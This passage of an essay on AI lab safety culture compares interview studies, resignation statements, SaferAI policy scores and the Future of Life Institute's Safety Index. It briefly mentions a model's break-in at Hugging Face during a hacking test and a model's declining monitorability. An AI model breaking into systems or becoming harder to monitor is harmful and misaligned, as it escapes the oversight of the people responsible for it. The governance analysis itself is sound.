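For *The Accessibility Paradox*, Marathe and Piper interviewed 20 blind and low-vision workers at American technology companies that ranged from a handful of employees to more than 70,000. Twelve had jobs in accessibility, which means making products and workplaces usable by disabled people. Their employers had accessibility teams, support lines and awareness events, but one data scientist still waited six months for permission to use a screen reader, which reads a screen aloud.

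Another company knew that blind employees could not properly use its performance evaluation tool, and agreed to replace it. A year later, managers announced that they had failed to build a new one and would go back to the old platform. This was a serious failure because the tool affected promotions and pay rises, but nobody had decided against accessibility.

Several interviewees thought the main obstacle was middle management. One head of accessibility said that the chief executive and executive committee agreed on the direction, but that the managers who had to carry it out already had 20 other priorities. Another was "a mighty team of one" and had to write a business case for hiring anyone else. An accessibility manager was told two years in a row that a request was not on the company's roadmap, and said that people now used AI as a reason to ignore accessibility.

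One software tester had to fit all their accessibility work into one day a week and began to burn out. The French operations manager in Birkinshaw and Gibson's study also spent one day a week on a second goal, and did well. But he had only one device to develop, while the tester's accessibility work could have filled the week. Contextual ambidexterity can easily become a way to assign someone a goal without giving them the time for it.

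Marathe and Piper attribute these failures to a lasting contradiction between including disabled workers and pursuing profit and productivity. They adopted paradox theory while analysing the interviews, so the study illustrates the theory but doesn't test it. Some of the obstacles also look quite solvable. After the data scientist won approval for the screen reader, every later blind engineer could simply install it. An economist would add that middle managers postponed accessibility because their own success depended on other things.

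They recruited participants through their own network and referrals, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are. But the interviews do show how absorption could happen in a lab whose leaders sincerely support safety. Each manager could postpone a test for a defensible reason, and the chief executive might never hear of it. A missed safety test is also easier to overlook than a colleague who can't open a form.

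A search of preprints found no survey or interview study of frontier lab staff from 2025 or 2026. One search may have missed some, and labs may survey their own staff privately. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition is the nearest thing to a collective statement, and it shows that many staff wanted a slowdown, but not whether their managers listened to warnings.

### Resignation statements

Without such studies, much of what outsiders know comes from people who quit, and they are not a representative group. Suppose a lab has 200 safety staff, 40 of whom think it neglects safety. In one year, a quarter of these critics (10 people) and a tenth of the other staff (16 people) leave. If five of the departing critics and only one of the others publish their reasons, five of the six statements will be critical, even though four-fifths of the original staff didn't share that view.

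Critics may also keep quiet. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the policy. Current staff have salaries and shares to protect too, so a lack of complaints from them is weak evidence that they are satisfied.

The number of resignations is therefore a poor measure of a lab's safety. A specific claim that someone could check is more useful. For example, internal records could show whether the Superalignment team got the computing power it was promised, whereas Leike's remark about "shiny products" was an opinion. A claim also deserves more weight if several people make it independently, or if the speaker could lose money by making it. A former employee who has joined a rival or a campaign group may be right, but has a reason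 to emphasise the old employer's faults.

### What companies promise in writing

Outside assessors avoid this selection problem by applying the same questions to every company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process, with equal weight for each of the four areas.

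Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers gave the initial scores and two more checked them for consistency. The researchers read only the policies, not research papers or the reports that companies publish about individual models.

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These figures partly reflect a demanding standard, since the older industries had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more than they do by adopting existing provisions.

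Independent oversight was especially rare. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. OpenAI scored well for having a Safety Advisory Group, but its leaders could make decisions without involving the group.

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, because its policy described safety drills, interviews with engineers about early warning signs, and attention to risk in daily work. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%, Anthropic for compulsory training in information security and xAI for stating that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

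Stelling and colleagues scored speak-up culture, meaning whether staff can safely raise concerns, as a separate criterion. Anthropic received 90% for promising to allow anonymous reporting, protect staff from retaliation, and avoid non-disparagement agreements that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. xAI received 75% for promising to protect whistleblowers.

Yet a few months after xAI published its policy, a former employee called safety "a dead org" there. The policy and the employee's description could both be accurate, because a company can promise to protect whistleblowers while employing hardly anyone to do safety work. xAI's draft policy had set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on cyber ability, and the final policy, published a month after the model's release, omitted them.

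The assessors acknowledge that a company may do better or worse than its policy suggests. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's scores are out of date because they cover an earlier policy that still contained its promise to pause.

### The AI Safety Index

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on written policies and other evidence, such as test results, lawsuits, lobbying and the treatment of whistleblowers. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, but the experts could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked. Five companies also answered a survey. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is 4 points, a C is 2 and an F is 0.

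The table compares these results with the SaferAI scores and with Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier.

| Company | SaferAI score for written policy | Index, summer 2025 | Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 16% | 1.23 | 0.65 |

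Anthropic and OpenAI lead in all three columns. Meta is level with Google DeepMind on written policy but well behind it in the index, which also covers research, testing and conduct. The two methods measure different things, so their agreement about the leaders is somewhat reassuring. They aren't fully independent, though, because the index also grades written policies, using SaferAI's list of indicators.

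Four of the five companies in the table improved over the year, even though the reviewers found that all four had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the company's overall score still rose by 0.02.

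That rise is too small to mean anything. If one of five reviewers raises a company's grade in one area from B to B+, the area's average rises by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01. The bigger problem is that an average lets good marks for openness offset the loss of a promise to stop. An observer looking for absorption should therefore give more weight to power to stop than to the overall grade.

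Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. None got more than a D+ in this category. Marks were also poor in December 2025, when Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" to see companies pursue superintelligence without a plan to manage it safely.

The institute campaigns on these issues, and its views affect what it measures. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. A lab could reject that policy and still test its models carefully. But the institute publishes its evidence, so readers can discount indicators they disagree with.

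Later events offer a rough check on the index, which stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. OpenAI had told the institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after the company was already using it widely, and the index recommended assessing internal dangers earlier. The Hugging Face incident in July suggests that this recommendation targeted roughly the right weakness, although the break-in happened during a test of hacking ability and not in everyday internal use. The grades were less helpful, since OpenAI had tied for the top grade in risk assessment.

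OpenAI also reported having no written policy that required it to tell authorities about a model too dangerous to release. Yet in August it voluntarily told the White House about its plan to delay Astra. xAI, by contrast, did worse in practice than on paper.

### How much of a lab works on safety?

A lab's share of staff devoted to safety would be a useful addition to these grades, but outsiders can rarely calculate it. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked in teams focused mainly on safety research. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and its team worked on immediate product safety, such as filters. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named teams, but none of the three said how many people worked on them.

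Even an honest number would depend on what the lab counted. The figures below are for an imaginary lab with 1,000 technical staff.

| Work counted as safety | Staff added | Total share |
|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment and dangerous abilities | 30 | 3% |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests | 50 | 8% |
| Filters and monitoring against misuse | 70 | 15% |
| Security | 150 | 30% |

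Depending on how it defined safety work, the lab could truthfully report that 3% or 30% of its technical staff worked on safety. The 3% figure is more useful for detecting absorption because it leaves out most of the work that a purely commercial company would pay for anyway. Even 3% may be too high, since some alignment research also improves products.

Computing power is even harder to divide between safety and capability, because one training run can make a model both safer and more useful. Somebody has to decide which goal to count it toward. Labs have published no comparable figures that show the split.

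*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) identifies 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from leading companies and universities, or about 12%. The share of work devoted to these topics may differ a lot from the share of papers. The study also argues that companies have commercial reasons not to investigate or publicise findings that could hurt sales or attract regulation. A lab could therefore publish many papers on alignment and very few on how its products harm people. Labs do sometimes release unwelcome results, as OpenAI did when it published Astra's decline in monitorability.

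### Where the two kinds of evidence agree and conflict

Staff and assessors agree most clearly about authority. The ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed struggled to get attention as a launch approached. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's leaders could override the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against its executives' wishes. Giving advisers a formal veto would address both complaints, provided they could use it without ruining their careers.

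Accounts conflict more often over whether people can speak freely. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies, while Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details of theirs. Reviewers thought the record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match the policy. They pointed to Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement and to complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. Some of these cases are disputed, and a few bad cases can't show how a company treats most complaints. Still, employees deciding whether to report a problem will probably pay more attention to how the company treated the last person who did than to its written policy.

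Assessors also tend to examine policies and board committees, which show what people at the top have agreed to, but the accessibility staff saw their goal stall among lower-level managers. A lab could therefore earn high marks for its policy even if its team leaders put off every inconvenient test.

An absence of staff complaints is the hardest evidence to grade. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no reported cases of whistleblowing or retaliation. Some reviewers gave the labs a little credit for this, while others thought there was not much to evaluate. Staff may have had nothing to report, or they may have been afraid to speak. One accessibility specialist suspected that blind colleagues who praised their employer were afraid. An outside body could learn more by anonymously asking a lab's staff every year whether they had seen a safety concern, whether they had reported it and what happened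 next.
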